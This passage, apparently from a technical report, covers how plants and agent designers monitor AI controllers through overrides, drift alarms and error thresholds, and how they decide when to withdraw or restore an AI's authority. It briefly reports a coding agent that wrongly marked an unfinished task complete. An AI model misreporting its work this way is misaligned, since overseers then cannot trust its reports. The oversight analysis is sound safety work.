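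Suppose the column's AI proposes 10.4 tonnes of steam an hour, the operator favours 10.0, and the operator always chooses the midpoint, 10.2. That is too close to the AI's figure if the operator knows of a fault the AI cannot detect, and too far from it if the operator has no extra information. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem, so a plant could show operators a list of the AI's inputs.

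The same introduction describes Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loan applications, in which people and an algorithm working together did better than either alone. The people added more value when they looked for contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them to decide when to override it.

A visible mistake can push people the other way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that people who have seen an algorithm err may discount its forecasts even when it still outperforms humans. One well-known error on the column could therefore keep the override rate high long after engineers had fixed the cause.

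### Approvals and interruptions with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, use full automatic approval more often than new users. By default, users have to approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

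Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Automatic approval moves the agent from level 3 to level 4 of the control ladder. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so has less need to interrupt. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show that experienced users disagreed with the agent more often. Anthropic takes the rise as a sign that these users were still actively monitoring the agent, but the figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

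The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these reasons, and all the data come from one company's product.

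Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the earlier column example, by contrast, the override rate fell while the AI was getting worse.

Knowledge of the task seems to help people rescue work that is going wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among those that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' still ended in verified success. Experts were people who understood the task, even if they had no programming experience, such as an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. But the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent, which may have exaggerated the link between expertise and success.

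### What carries over to a plant

Overrides are likely to be most useful where the AI has little relevant data and the operator has another source of information. This was the case with new products at the car-parts retailer, and could be the case on the column with an unfamiliar feed or in the first days after a repair. Skilled staff often have such information. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an estimate from a trial of student advising at Georgia State University that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm.

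The override rate is likely to be as poor a guide in a plant as it was for the car-parts merchants.

The profit figures do not carry over to a plant, because its losses can be concentrated in a few rare events. Suppose 1,000 unnecessary overrides on the column each waste €20 of steam, while one necessary override prevents a shutdown costing €100,000. Together, the overrides save €80,000. But a two-week trial with 12 overrides a day would include only 168 overrides, and would probably record only wasted steam.

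Operators also have less time than retail managers. Zalando's managers usually reviewed prices once a week, while the column's AI makes an adjustment every five minutes. An operator may have no time to call a supplier or ask a colleague to inspect a valve, so hurried overrides could be worse than those in the retail studies.

Mistakes in coding are often easier to undo than mistakes in a plant. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API to be irreversible. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but an operator cannot undo hours of poor separation in the column. Letting the AI act and interrupting it later is therefore riskier in a plant.

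*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) argues that experiments with online workers often fail to capture what real decision-makers know and how complex their institutions are. Students running a simulated plant in a laboratory study may lack that knowledge too. The paper also argues that even a field trial's results may no longer apply if the algorithm's false-positive rate changes, because people may then rely on it differently. Engineers should therefore measure the operators' catch rate again after retraining the AI.

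### Weighing an override by what the operator knew

An override is stronger evidence against the AI if the operator had relevant information that the AI lacked. The override log should therefore record what the operator knew, in addition to a reason code, so that engineers can check whether the AI had the same information.

| What the operator knew | Example on the column | How engineers should treat the override |
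|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the AI's inputs | A colleague reports a leaking steam valve | Strong evidence that the AI's setting was unsuitable |
| A contradiction in the AI's output | The AI raises and lowers the steam repeatedly while the readings are steady | A good reason to check the AI at once |
| A goal the AI was not given | The product tank is nearly full, so the column has to slow down | Evidence that the AI's goals are incomplete, even if its setting suited the product's purity |
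| Nothing beyond the AI's own data | The operator prefers slightly more reflux | Weak evidence until the laboratory result arrives |
| An unrelated event | Another unit shut down the night before | Evidence about the operator's caution, not the AI |

In the first worked example of the override formula, operators overrode the AI about 12 times a day and were right 29% of the time. Suppose that overrides based on facts missing from the AI's inputs catch 20% of its errors and affect only 0.2% of its sound adjustments. Operators would then make fewer than two of these informed overrides a day, and 67% would be right, compared with 23% of the other ten.

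Those ten would still stop about twice as many errors in total, so operators should remain free to make such overrides. But the distinction between informed and other overrides matters when engineers use them to judge the AI. If the AI's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, engineers would need about seven days to detect the change by counting all overrides and about ten days by counting only informed ones, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations. However, a general rise in caution, such as after a shutdown elsewhere, should affect the informed count much less.

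A single informed override can also justify reducing the AI's authority before any count reaches a threshold. If an operator overrides the AI because a steam valve is leaking, and the AI has no information about the leak, its next adjustments may be wrong too. The supervisor can withdraw the AI's authority over the steam until someone repairs the valve, and leave the AI in control of the reflux settings if engineers confirm that the leak does not affect them.

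## Controllers that operators switch off: the record of advanced process control

Plant operators have been switching off advanced process control software since the 1980s. Most of this software uses model predictive control (MPC), which calculates settings from a model of the process. Many MPC controllers have lost their authority without anyone formally deciding to withdraw it, because some operators turned them off and others left them on with almost nothing to control.

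### How model predictive control works

An MPC controller has a model of how each setting it can change affects each measurement it has to control. At regular intervals, it repeats four steps:

1. It reads the current state of the process.
2. It uses the model to predict the measurements over a fixed period, such as the next six hours.
3. It finds the series of settings that should cost least while keeping the measurements within their limits.
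4. It applies the first setting in the series, discards the rest and starts again with new readings.

Most of the profit from advanced process control comes from running the plant close to its limits, for example with the lowest steam flow that still gives a pure enough product. This requires accurate predictions. Control gets worse when the model differs from the real process, a gap that *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) calls model-plant mismatch.

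Suppose an MPC controller, instead of the AI, sets the column's steam. The product contains 1.0% impurity and the target is 0.8%. According to the model, each extra 0.1 tonnes of steam an hour removes 0.1 percentage points of impurity, so a simple controller that tries to close the whole gap at once adds 0.2 tonnes an hour. If the steam has half the expected effect, the impurity falls to 0.9%, then 0.85%, and approaches the target slowly. If it has twice the expected effect, the impurity drops to 0.6%, the controller removes the added steam, and the impurity returns to 1.0% and keeps swinging between the two values. Real controllers usually make smaller moves, which lets them tolerate larger model errors but slows their response.

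### Why the model stops matching the plant

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) notes that something as simple as a fouled heat exchanger can make a model inaccurate. On the column, deposits in the exchanger that heats the bottom liquid would reduce the effect of extra steam. A new feed can change the effect of both steam and reflux. A lower production rate can lengthen the delay between a change and its result, so the controller reacts too soon.

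Sticking valves cause a different problem. If the controller sets a target of 10.2 tonnes of steam an hour, a sticking valve may hold the flow at 10.0 and then let it jump to 10.4. Updating the MPC model would not repair the valve. The 2006 article cites studies in which 40–80% of a plant's basic controls could have been significantly improved.

A change in the plant's goals can also expose errors that were in the controller's model from the start. When a plant switches from maximizing production to saving energy, the controller works against different limits and relies on parts of the model that may never have mattered before. Finding the faulty part is slow. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) describes a controller for a crude oil column with 40 adjustable settings and 94 controlled measurements, so there are 3,760 possible pairings to check.

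### Where the failure figures come from

The most familiar figures on controller decline appear together in the 2006 article, but their origins differ.

| Figure | Origin | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average uptime of 86% | A survey reported by Shell, cited from a 2002 trade article | Survey |
| Average uptime of 77% in ethylene plants | A study by the benchmarking firm Solomon, cited from the same 2002 article | Survey |
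| Half the original value left within three years | A 2003 conference paper by Treiber and colleagues | Described as common, not as an average |
| 25% of applications fail within months and 40% within about three years | No source named | Apparently the author's estimate |

David Shook, who wrote the article, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. In his breakdown, the 40% had inadequate support and no monitoring. Another 25% had good support but no monitoring and continued to deliver reduced benefits. Only the last 10%, with adequate support and online monitoring, delivered increasing benefits. Shook had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the article describes no sample behind the percentages.

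The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the uptime surveys. If 65% of controllers failed within three years and stayed off, average uptime among controllers older than three years could not exceed 35%. The surveys may have left out abandoned controllers, or companies may have restarted many of them. The article describes controllers that are shut down and recommissioned several times.

Later figures are not much more reliable. Imubit, which sells AI for industrial plants, states in *AIO Insights & Resources* that roughly 65% of unmaintained projects are disabled within three years. This equals the sum of Shook's 25% and 40%, so it may repeat the 2006 estimate. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019), a marketing notice, cites a user survey in which benefits fell by an average of 30–50% within three years.

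Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* cites a 2020 finding by the consultancy McKinsey that, in some industrial companies, fewer than 10% of installed systems were active or properly optimised. That figure is for the worst companies and should not be read as an average. None of these sources includes a new uptime survey to compare with the 2002 figures, and the evidence from 2026 comes mainly from individual companies.

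### Four service factors for one month

The service factor is the share of time, or of available variables, for which a controller is on. Companies can calculate it in several ways, with very different results.

Suppose the column runs for 600 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month and is shut for maintenance for the other 120. The MPC controller is on for 540 hours. It controls the steam throughout, but operators take the reflux out of its control for 300 of those hours. The steam setting is also stuck for 360 hours at a limit that operators have narrowed.

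| What the plant counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole month | 540 / 720 | 75% |
| Share of the column's running time | 540 / 600 | 90% |
| Share of both variables' running time under control | (540 + 240) / (2 × 600) | 65% |
| Share of both variables' running time with room to move | (180 + 240) / (2 × 600) | 35% |

Mipac treats utilisation below 80% on critical processes as a warning sign. The column falls below that threshold on the first calculation but not on the second. The second is the fairer measure of how often operators choose to use the controller, since they can't use it while the column is shut.

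The last calculation is a simple version of what the 2008 article calls effective utilisation, which measures how much freedom the controller has to act. It needs careful interpretation because a good controller often runs at a limit by design. If the steam valve is fully open and more steam would be profitable, the controller is working correctly. The figure of 35% counts only the hours lost to limits that operators narrowed.

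### How a controller can be on and useless

Suppose a controller may normally set the steam flow between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour. After a difficult night, an operator narrows the range to between 9.9 and 10.1, and nobody widens it again. A month later, a heavier feed needs 10.6 tonnes an hour. The controller stays at 10.1 and the product goes off specification, although the controller has been on the whole time.

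This withdraws part of the controller's authority, and it may have been sensible on the first night. But if nobody records a reason or sets a review date, a precaution meant to be temporary can become permanent.

The 2008 article attributes narrowed limits to poor controller performance or a lack of training. According to a white paper on Process Online, an engineering news site, operators may also confine the controller to a range they consider safe, disable some of its variables or fail to restore its normal configuration after an upset.

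Operators may also switch off a controller that is working correctly. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 conference paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives the example of a paper machine with two steam pressures and two moisture targets. When one steam pressure reached its limit, the MPC let the first moisture reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. Separate controllers would have kept the first on target and left the second further off. An operator used to separate controllers could easily mistake the compromise for an overreaction, turn the MPC off and leave it off for the rest of the shift.

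Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, argues in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that operators are obliged to switch off a controller whose behaviour nobody can explain, because they have to keep the plant safe. The article also describes two operators who faced equipment failures on similar units. One saw that a broken belt on a cooling fan would raise the temperature and make the controller cut the feed. That operator adjusted the model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and normal operation resumed within 20 minutes. The other operator could say only that the controller had cut the feed.

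As with other overrides, engineers need to know the operator's reason before they treat a switch-off as evidence against the controller.

### What to measure besides uptime

In Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, the consultant Allan Kern argues that a low service factor reveals a controller that is off, but a high one does not show that it is healthy. Controllers commonly stay on while performing badly. Kern also objects to judging a controller by the measurements it is meant to improve, such as product purity, because many other things affect them. Kern proposes keeping the service factor and adding three measures:

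- how much the controller moves the settings under its control
- the estimated financial benefit of those movements
- how often operators change a set point, an output or a control mode

The first measure would reveal the column's narrowed steam limits, because the steam setting would hardly move. But frequent movement does not show that a controller is helping. In the earlier example where steam had twice the expected effect, the controller moved the steam constantly and made the product worse. Kern also has an interest in criticising model-based control, because he invented a patented control method that does not use detailed process models.

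The third measure, how often operators intervene, resembles the override rate but covers every control loop, including those the AI does not touch. Kern suggests an industry guideline for interventions per hour, like the existing ones for alarms. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026), from a vendor of monitoring software, recommends ranking loops by how often operators intervene. It notes that interventions are normal during startups, but that frequent ones in steady operation may come from a sticking valve or a noisy sensor. A rise in interventions on the column would therefore be a reason to inspect the valve before concluding that the AI is at fault.

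Engineers can also compare the column's performance with the controller on and off, as the 2006 article suggests. The comparison can mislead if operators switch the controller off mainly during upsets, since the "off" hours will then look bad whatever the controller contributes. A fairer comparison uses periods with similar feed, production rate and weather.

### Company programmes to keep controllers working

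The petrochemical company Braskem built a maintenance programme from its experience with 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. In *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, a 2013 International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) conference paper, Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira sort the causes of a low service factor into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nobody calculates performance indicators or measures model quality |
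| Performance | Poor tuning, inadequate models, software faults |
| Design | An overcomplicated controller, wrong times on laboratory samples, no provision for product changes |
| Equipment | Faulty instruments, computers or networks |
| People | Operators lack training, support or trust in the system |
| Management | Staff leave, repairs take too long, nobody reports the benefits clearly |

Most of the causes concern people or management. The paper does not count how often each one occurred, so the number of causes in a category is weak evidence of that category's importance. One cause is that operators hesitate to turn a controller back on if they don't know why someone turned it off, which bears directly on restoring authority.

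Under Braskem's programme, engineers check each controller's status every day. Every month, they issue a report and meet staff from production, operations and maintenance to follow up problems. Once a year, they audit the controller and train operators, supervisors and production engineers. They retune controllers and update models when needed. Moreira and colleagues call these actions efficient but give no service factors from before and after, so the paper does not show how much the programme helped.

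Saudi Aramco has a similar arrangement for more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities. Forbes and colleagues, two of whom worked there, describe daily to weekly checks by site engineers, monthly to quarterly checks of the models, and less frequent reports to management. In their experience, controllers were clearly better used where operators had basic MPC training and communicated well with engineers. Better overall management may explain both the better use of controllers and the training and communication.

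Such programmes need staff time. Dhaliwal, a consultant, estimates in *Making APC Work* that the engineers responsible for these controllers spend only 15–20% of their time on them, alongside other work such as alarm management and troubleshooting. Dhaliwal blames the belief that a controller needs little attention once it is running.

### Adapting the controller before replacing its model

The standard remedy for mismatch is re-identification, which means fitting a new model to fresh data. Engineers usually have to disturb the process to get informative data, because data from a column in steady operation show little about how it responds to change. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, software made small test changes to seven settings at once for about four days while the controller stayed on. Forbes and colleagues report that this was much quicker than the original test with the controller off,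 but engineers still had to check the new models and find out why the process had changed.

*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first tests whether the controller's performance is still acceptable. If it is not, the software adjusts the controller's tuning, and it replaces the model with a re-identified one only if that fails.

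The test compares recent performance with a baseline of acceptable operation. The researchers summarise each 12-hour window with eight numbers: the average and the variance of energy efficiency, cost, limit violations and total demand. They then calculate a single distance from the baseline:

T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of eight numbers, μ is their average in the baseline, and Σ records how much they normally vary and how they vary together. With only two numbers, the formula becomes:

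T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

The values a and b are the distances of the two numbers from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is their correlation. Suppose the column's feed rate and steam use normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, T² is 4.2. If steam use is two standard deviations above average and the feed rate is two below, T² is 80. Each number is equally far from its average in both cases, but using more steam for less feed suggests a problem. The usual 95% threshold for two numbers is about 6.0, so only the second case exceeds it.

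With eight numbers, the threshold is 15.51. About one acceptable window in 20 would exceed it by chance if the baseline followed a normal distribution. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline was not quite normal and treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. In their experiments, the distance had to stay above the threshold for three days before the software changed anything.

The software then adjusts the tuning by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of actions. It compares the controller's earlier estimate of future cost with the actual cost since then plus the latest estimate, and changes the tuning to reduce the difference. These changes add safety margins inside the limits and penalties for extreme settings. If they stop reducing T² while it is still above 15.51, the software re-identifies the model and resets the tuning.

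Tests of the method used a detailed simulation of a district heating network with five groups of consumers. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heating station every five minutes and predicted six hours ahead. The baseline came from 35 days of acceptable operation. In each case, the change began after three days.

| Change in the simulation | What restored acceptable performance |
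|---|---|
| The water left the station 1°C cooler than the controller had requested | Adjusting the tuning |
| Heat demand moved slightly outside the range of the model's training data | Adjusting the tuning |
| Heat demand moved far outside that range | Re-identifying the model |

In the first two cases, T² was consistently below the threshold again after day eight, about five days after the change. In the second, the controller violated its limits less often but was slightly less efficient. The software had made it more cautious, much as an operator does by narrowing a controller's limits, but did so in response to measured performance.

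Three simulated cases cannot show how often the method would raise false alarms or choose the wrong remedy in a real plant. T² also includes demand, so an unusual load can raise it even if the controller is performing well. The controller keeps full authority throughout, and would make 1,440 adjustments in five days on the column. A plant could use the same test but give the controller less authority while the software adapts it.

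### What carries over to machine-learned controllers

The prediction model in the heating network was already a neural network, so this kind of monitoring does not depend on a conventional model, only on performance measures and a baseline. But a machine-learned controller is harder to inspect. Forbes and colleagues explain that many engineers prefer simple MPC models described by three numbers: the size of a response, its delay and its speed. Someone who is not a control expert can judge whether those numbers are plausible. A neural network that chooses the steam setting directly has no such numbers, so engineers have to test its behaviour instead.

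Learned controllers also need regular maintenance. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run in car-parts factories since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs of models, each a simulator for one product and a controller trained on that simulator. The software retrained the models for each product 3.2 times a quarter on average. Declining performance prompted 32% of these retrainings, and changes to equipment or the process prompted the rest. Only 78% of the retrained models passed their tests, so a conventional controller always runs in parallel, ready to take over. These are the supplier's own figures.

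Operators also overrode learned controllers that had passed every technical test. At one factory, Gu and colleagues removed the scoring penalty for controllers that departed from the operators' usual settings. Over six months, operators overrode 23% of the controllers deployed without this penalty. The trial covered only 15 controllers, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the percentage is approximate at best.

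The penalty carries half the weight in the score:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process stability − 0.5 × difference from usual settings

This should make overrides less common, but it also favours controllers that imitate the operators. If the column's operators habitually use too much steam, an AI selected this way may do the same, and they won't override it. Its low override rate would then be even weaker evidence that its settings are right.

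A controller trained in simulation can have a model-plant mismatch from its first day. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses one that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. It operated stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. The researchers had calibrated the simulator with real data, but its energy totals differed from measurements by 5–6% over two days.

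In that factory, rule-based control takes over if the temperature in a storage tank leaves a fixed range (45–85°C during production). The learned controller resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range. A service factor based only on whether someone has enabled the learned controller would count these interruptions as time in service. The plant should subtract the time under rule-based control and report the number of takeovers separately, because ten short takeovers can give the same service factor as one long one but indicate different faults.

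## Combining the signals and setting thresholds

When an AI system may have become worse, a plant can make the mistake of withdrawing authority from a system that still works well, or of leaving a worsened one in charge. The threshold for withdrawal should depend on how serious each mistake would be. The system crosses that threshold when the error rate, the overrides and the input data together suggest a decline strongly enough.

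### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that the system has worsened. C is the cost of withdrawing its authority needlessly, such as the extra steam that the fallback uses. L is the extra loss if a worsened system keeps its authority until the next review instead of losing it now.

If the plant withdraws authority, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the withdrawal is needless only if the system is still sound. If the plant does nothing, the expected cost is p × L. Withdrawal is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

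p > C / (C + L)

Suppose engineers review the column every week, a false alarm costs €40,000 (C), and missing a real decline costs €160,000 (L). The threshold is 40,000/200,000, so the plant should withdraw authority once the probability of a real decline reaches 20%. The AI is probably still working well at that point, but missing a decline costs four times as much as a false alarm.

Smaller steps have their own thresholds. If narrowing the AI's steam limits costs €5,000 when it isn't needed and avoids €45,000 of losses when it is, the threshold for that step is 10%. Thresholds also depend on the fallback. If the conventional controller would do no better than the worsened AI, L is zero and withdrawal never saves money.

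Both costs are estimates, and the threshold depends on them. It rises to 33% if L is halved to €80,000 and falls to 11% if L is doubled to €320,000.

### Turning alarms into a probability

An alarm's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the alarm if the system has worsened divided by the chance if it has not. If the drift alarm sounds in 30% of weeks when the system has worsened and 10% of other weeks, its ratio is 3. If the override rate rises noticeably in 40% of weeks when the system has worsened and 10% of other weeks, its ratio is 4.

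Likelihood ratios multiply the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the probability p. Suppose we estimate from past records that there is a 5% chance in any week that the AI has worsened.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 | 5% | Carry on |
| Drift alarm | 0.053 × 3 = 0.158 | 14% | Inspect |
| Drift alarm and rise in overrides | 0.158 × 4 = 0.632 | 39% | Withdraw |

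At a probability of 14%, doing nothing has an expected cost of about €22,000 and withdrawal about €35,000. An inspection that settled the question at once would be worth up to €22,000, so a few extra laboratory samples are well worth their cost. At 39%, doing nothing costs about €62,000 and withdrawal €25,000. Engineers should still inspect the column, but with the fallback running it.

Laboratory checks can be combined with the other signals in the same way. Suppose "worsened" means that the error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. A check that finds an error then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a clean check has a ratio of 95/99, or 0.96. A day of 20 clean checks multiplies the odds by about 0.44, which lowers the probability that the system has worsened from 39% to 22%, still above the threshold. A second clean day lowers it to 11%.

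The weak points are the starting probability and the ratios. If the starting probability is 2% instead of 5%, the two alarms together raise it to just under 20%, and the AI keeps its authority. If it is 10%, they raise it to 57%. The ratios are hard to measure because real declines are rare. If the drift alarm sounded in three of ten past declines, the true share of declines that trigger it could be from about 7% to 65%, so the ratio could be below 1 or above 6. Engineers should try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

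### Two alarms with one cause

Multiplying 3 by 4 is correct only if one alarm does not make the other more likely, whether or not the system has worsened. A planned switch to a new feed breaks this condition because it changes the column's readings and may also lead operators who don't know the feed to override the AI more often, even if the AI handles the new feed well.

If the alarms were independent, both would occur in 1% of the weeks when the AI was sound and 12% of the weeks when it wasn't, a ratio of 12. If feed changes instead cause both to occur in 4% of the sound weeks, and the 12% stays the same, the ratio falls to 3. The probability that the AI is unsound is then 14%, the same as with the drift alarm alone. The plant should inspect, but multiplying the alarms' separate ratios would have led it to withdraw the AI's authority. Engineers can avoid this mistake by counting how often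 the alarms have occurred together, instead of counting each separately.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake in software. An AI agent resumed a coding task after an earlier attempt had failed without changing anything. The task list showed most steps as complete and the project folder contained no unfinished edits, so the agent marked the rest complete and wrongly declared the task done. Both clues came from the same failed attempt, so their agreement added no evidence.

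Signals that share a source can share its errors, so checking them requires evidence from a different source. If the drift software and the operators both rely on the same faulty thermometer, a laboratory sample or a second thermometer is more informative than another alarm based on the faulty one. An override by an operator who has seen a leaking valve is also largely independent of the drift alarm.

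Good product quality can mislead in the opposite direction, because it reflects the operators' corrections as well as the AI's settings. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. If an AI is right 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the final results are right. On the column, 0.8% of adjustments are uncaught errors whether the AI gets 2% wrong and operators catch 60% of those errors, or it gets 4% wrong and they catch 80%. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that judged the AI by the corrected results gave it 36% too much authority.

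### Warning levels and persistence rules

Many plants will want two thresholds instead of one. On the column, engineers could set a warning level at 10%, where they run extra checks, and an action level at 20%, where they withdraw the system's authority. A CUSUM chart can also have two levels.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose three levels of response. When a measure crosses a hard threshold, the system may choose only from a narrower range of actions. If the breach persists, a more conservative policy takes over, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. They advise setting the thresholds by weighing missed declines, false alarms, delay and the reviewers' workload against one another. The paper is conceptual and does not test the scheme.

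A persistence rule requires an alarm to continue for some time before anyone acts on it. Suppose a daily drift alarm goes off on 5% of days when the AI is working properly and on 60% of days after its performance has worsened. If each day's result is independent of the others, the averages are as follows.

| Consecutive days required | Time between false alarms | Delay after a real decline |
|---|---|---|
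| 1 | 20 days | 1.7 days |
| 2 | 420 days | 4.4 days |
| 3 | about 8,400 days | 9.1 days |

Alarms on successive days often share a cause, so requiring a second day of alarms prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the days were independent. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring the next day, because the same feed or hot weather continues, the two-day rule gives a false alarm about every 80 days instead of every 420. The rule also ignores isolated alarms, so an alarm every other day would never satisfy it, although a CUSUM would add those alarms up.

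Several recent designs for AI agents reduce authority only when a problem persists, but act faster in serious cases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that delegate work to AI, withdraws authority when the error rate exceeds its threshold for two consecutive work cycles, or immediately after a critical error. It also withdraws authority when the team no longer has enough people to check the output, which none of the three signals measures.

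Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, decide when to withdraw an agent's authority using the share of outputs that people had to correct over a whole window, so that the agent does not lose authority because of one odd result. Unfamiliar inputs can also trigger withdrawal. Their pilot measured how well the system recovered its quality after a change of topic, but did not test the withdrawal rule.

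The signals need not all trigger the same response. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that repair computer networks. In that design, a high failure rate in one category of incident automatically lowers the agent's authority for that category. A pattern of overrides triggers a review first, which would suit the column too.

### A stricter threshold for restoration

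With a single threshold of 20%, a probability that wandered between 18% and 22% could move control back and forth at every review. Each handover takes work and may disturb the column. Let K be the cost of one handover, in either direction. Adding it to the earlier comparison gives two thresholds:

withdraw when p > (C + K) / (C + L)

restore when p < (C − K) / (C + L)

If K is €10,000, the plant withdraws authority above 25% and restores it below 15%. Between the two, it leaves the system's authority unchanged. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats have one too.

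Once the AI has dropped to level 2, operators respond to it differently, so the old alarms may stop even if nothing has been repaired. Engineers should lower p only when they have new evidence, such as clean results from shadow running.

The designs for AI agents make authority harder to restore than to withdraw, though they do not calculate costs to do so. Under *HAIF*, any team member can reduce the AI's authority without approval, while an increase takes three, five or eight cycles, depending on the level. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also lets an agent lose autonomy without anyone's permission but requires a person to authorise each increase.

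Weber and Taneja require an agent that has lost authority to pass the full promotion test again. Its correction rate has to be below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Taken literally, the second condition would fail an agent that needed no corrections in either window. If the AI is sound, every extra week that an unnecessarily strict test keeps it at level 2 costs the column's owner €40,000.

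### Why a rate cannot prevent a single catastrophe

Engineers can learn something from an error rate only after several errors, and one catastrophic action can do all its damage before the rate moves. A rare disaster also barely changes an average. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let the company's cars pass stopped school buses. Such encounters are a tiny share of all driving, so a car could mishandle them and still have an excellent average.

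Suppose an operator's approval of a dangerous action costs €50 and a wrong action would cost €10 million. Under the cost rule, approval is worthwhile unless the chance of a wrong action is below about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need 600,000 uneventful cases to be 95% confident of that. If the plant takes this action once a day, collecting them would take more than 1,600 years.

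*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reaches the same conclusion for software. When a deployment cannot produce enough observations to rule out a rare, severe failure, a clean record does not justify more authority, and some actions should always need a person's approval. A good record on one kind of action is also not evidence of safety on another. Hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that the agent can safely change passwords. Likewise, thousands of good steam adjustments on the column don't show how the AI would handle a startup.

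Rules that respond to the first critical error, as in *HAIF*, can prevent only later ones. Preventing the first requires protection that acts beforehand, such as required approval or the hard limits and automatic trips described in the next section.

### How long a system can run before quality falls too far

Engineers can also use a steady decline to plan the next review. Azevedo models quality as a value that falls at an average rate, μ, with random ups and downs around the trend. The first-passage time is how long it takes to reach a floor for the first time. If the margin above the floor is B, the average is:

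T = B / μ

Suppose 99% of the column's adjustments are within tolerance, and the plant's minimum is 96%. If fouling lowers the share within tolerance by half a percentage point a month, the three-point margin lasts six months on average.

The random variation changes the spread of these times but not their average. If quality also varies randomly by about half a point in a typical month, the time until it first reaches the floor has a standard deviation of about two and a half months. The chance that quality has already reached the floor is then 58% by six months but only 6% by three, so a review after three months is much safer than one at the six-month average.

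In the full model, B is the best quality the arrangement can sustain, minus both the floor and a penalty for complicated workflows. Azevedo works through a reconstructed software-delivery process with a ceiling of 86%, a floor of 75% and a penalty of 4.6 points. That leaves 6.4 points, which last 5.3 periods at a loss of 1.2 points per period.

The only tests were simulations that shared the model's assumptions. Doubling the rate of decline halved the time, as predicted, but the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. If the column behaved the same way, its actual time would be about five months rather than the predicted six.

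Measuring the decline is a bigger problem. At 20 checks a day, a month's error rate has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, as large as the monthly loss. If the estimated loss is 0.5 points a month but the true loss could be from 0.3 to 0.7, the margin could last four to ten months. The model also assumes a steady decline, so it suits fouling and corrosion but gives no warning of a sensor that fails overnight.

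### When errors come in clusters

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study AI agents whose errors come in bursts. A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit may mislead it again. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents. In its simplest form the rate is:

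λ(t) = μ + sum over past incidents of a × e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

The background rate is now μ, a is the jump after each incident, tᵢ is the time of incident i, and τ sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose the column's checks have a background rate of 0.1 errors a day, each error adds 0.25, and τ is two days. The long-run average is then 0.2 errors a day, which matches the usual 1% error rate on 20 checks a day. Just after three errors in quick succession, the expected rate is 0.85 a day, more than four times the average. After a week without errors, it falls to about 0.12.

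If errors cluster like this, even a sound system will have bad days, so three errors in a day are weaker evidence of a lasting decline than they would be if errors were independent. They also make it more likely that the next few days will be bad. Together, these points favour withdrawing authority for a short period rather than a long one.

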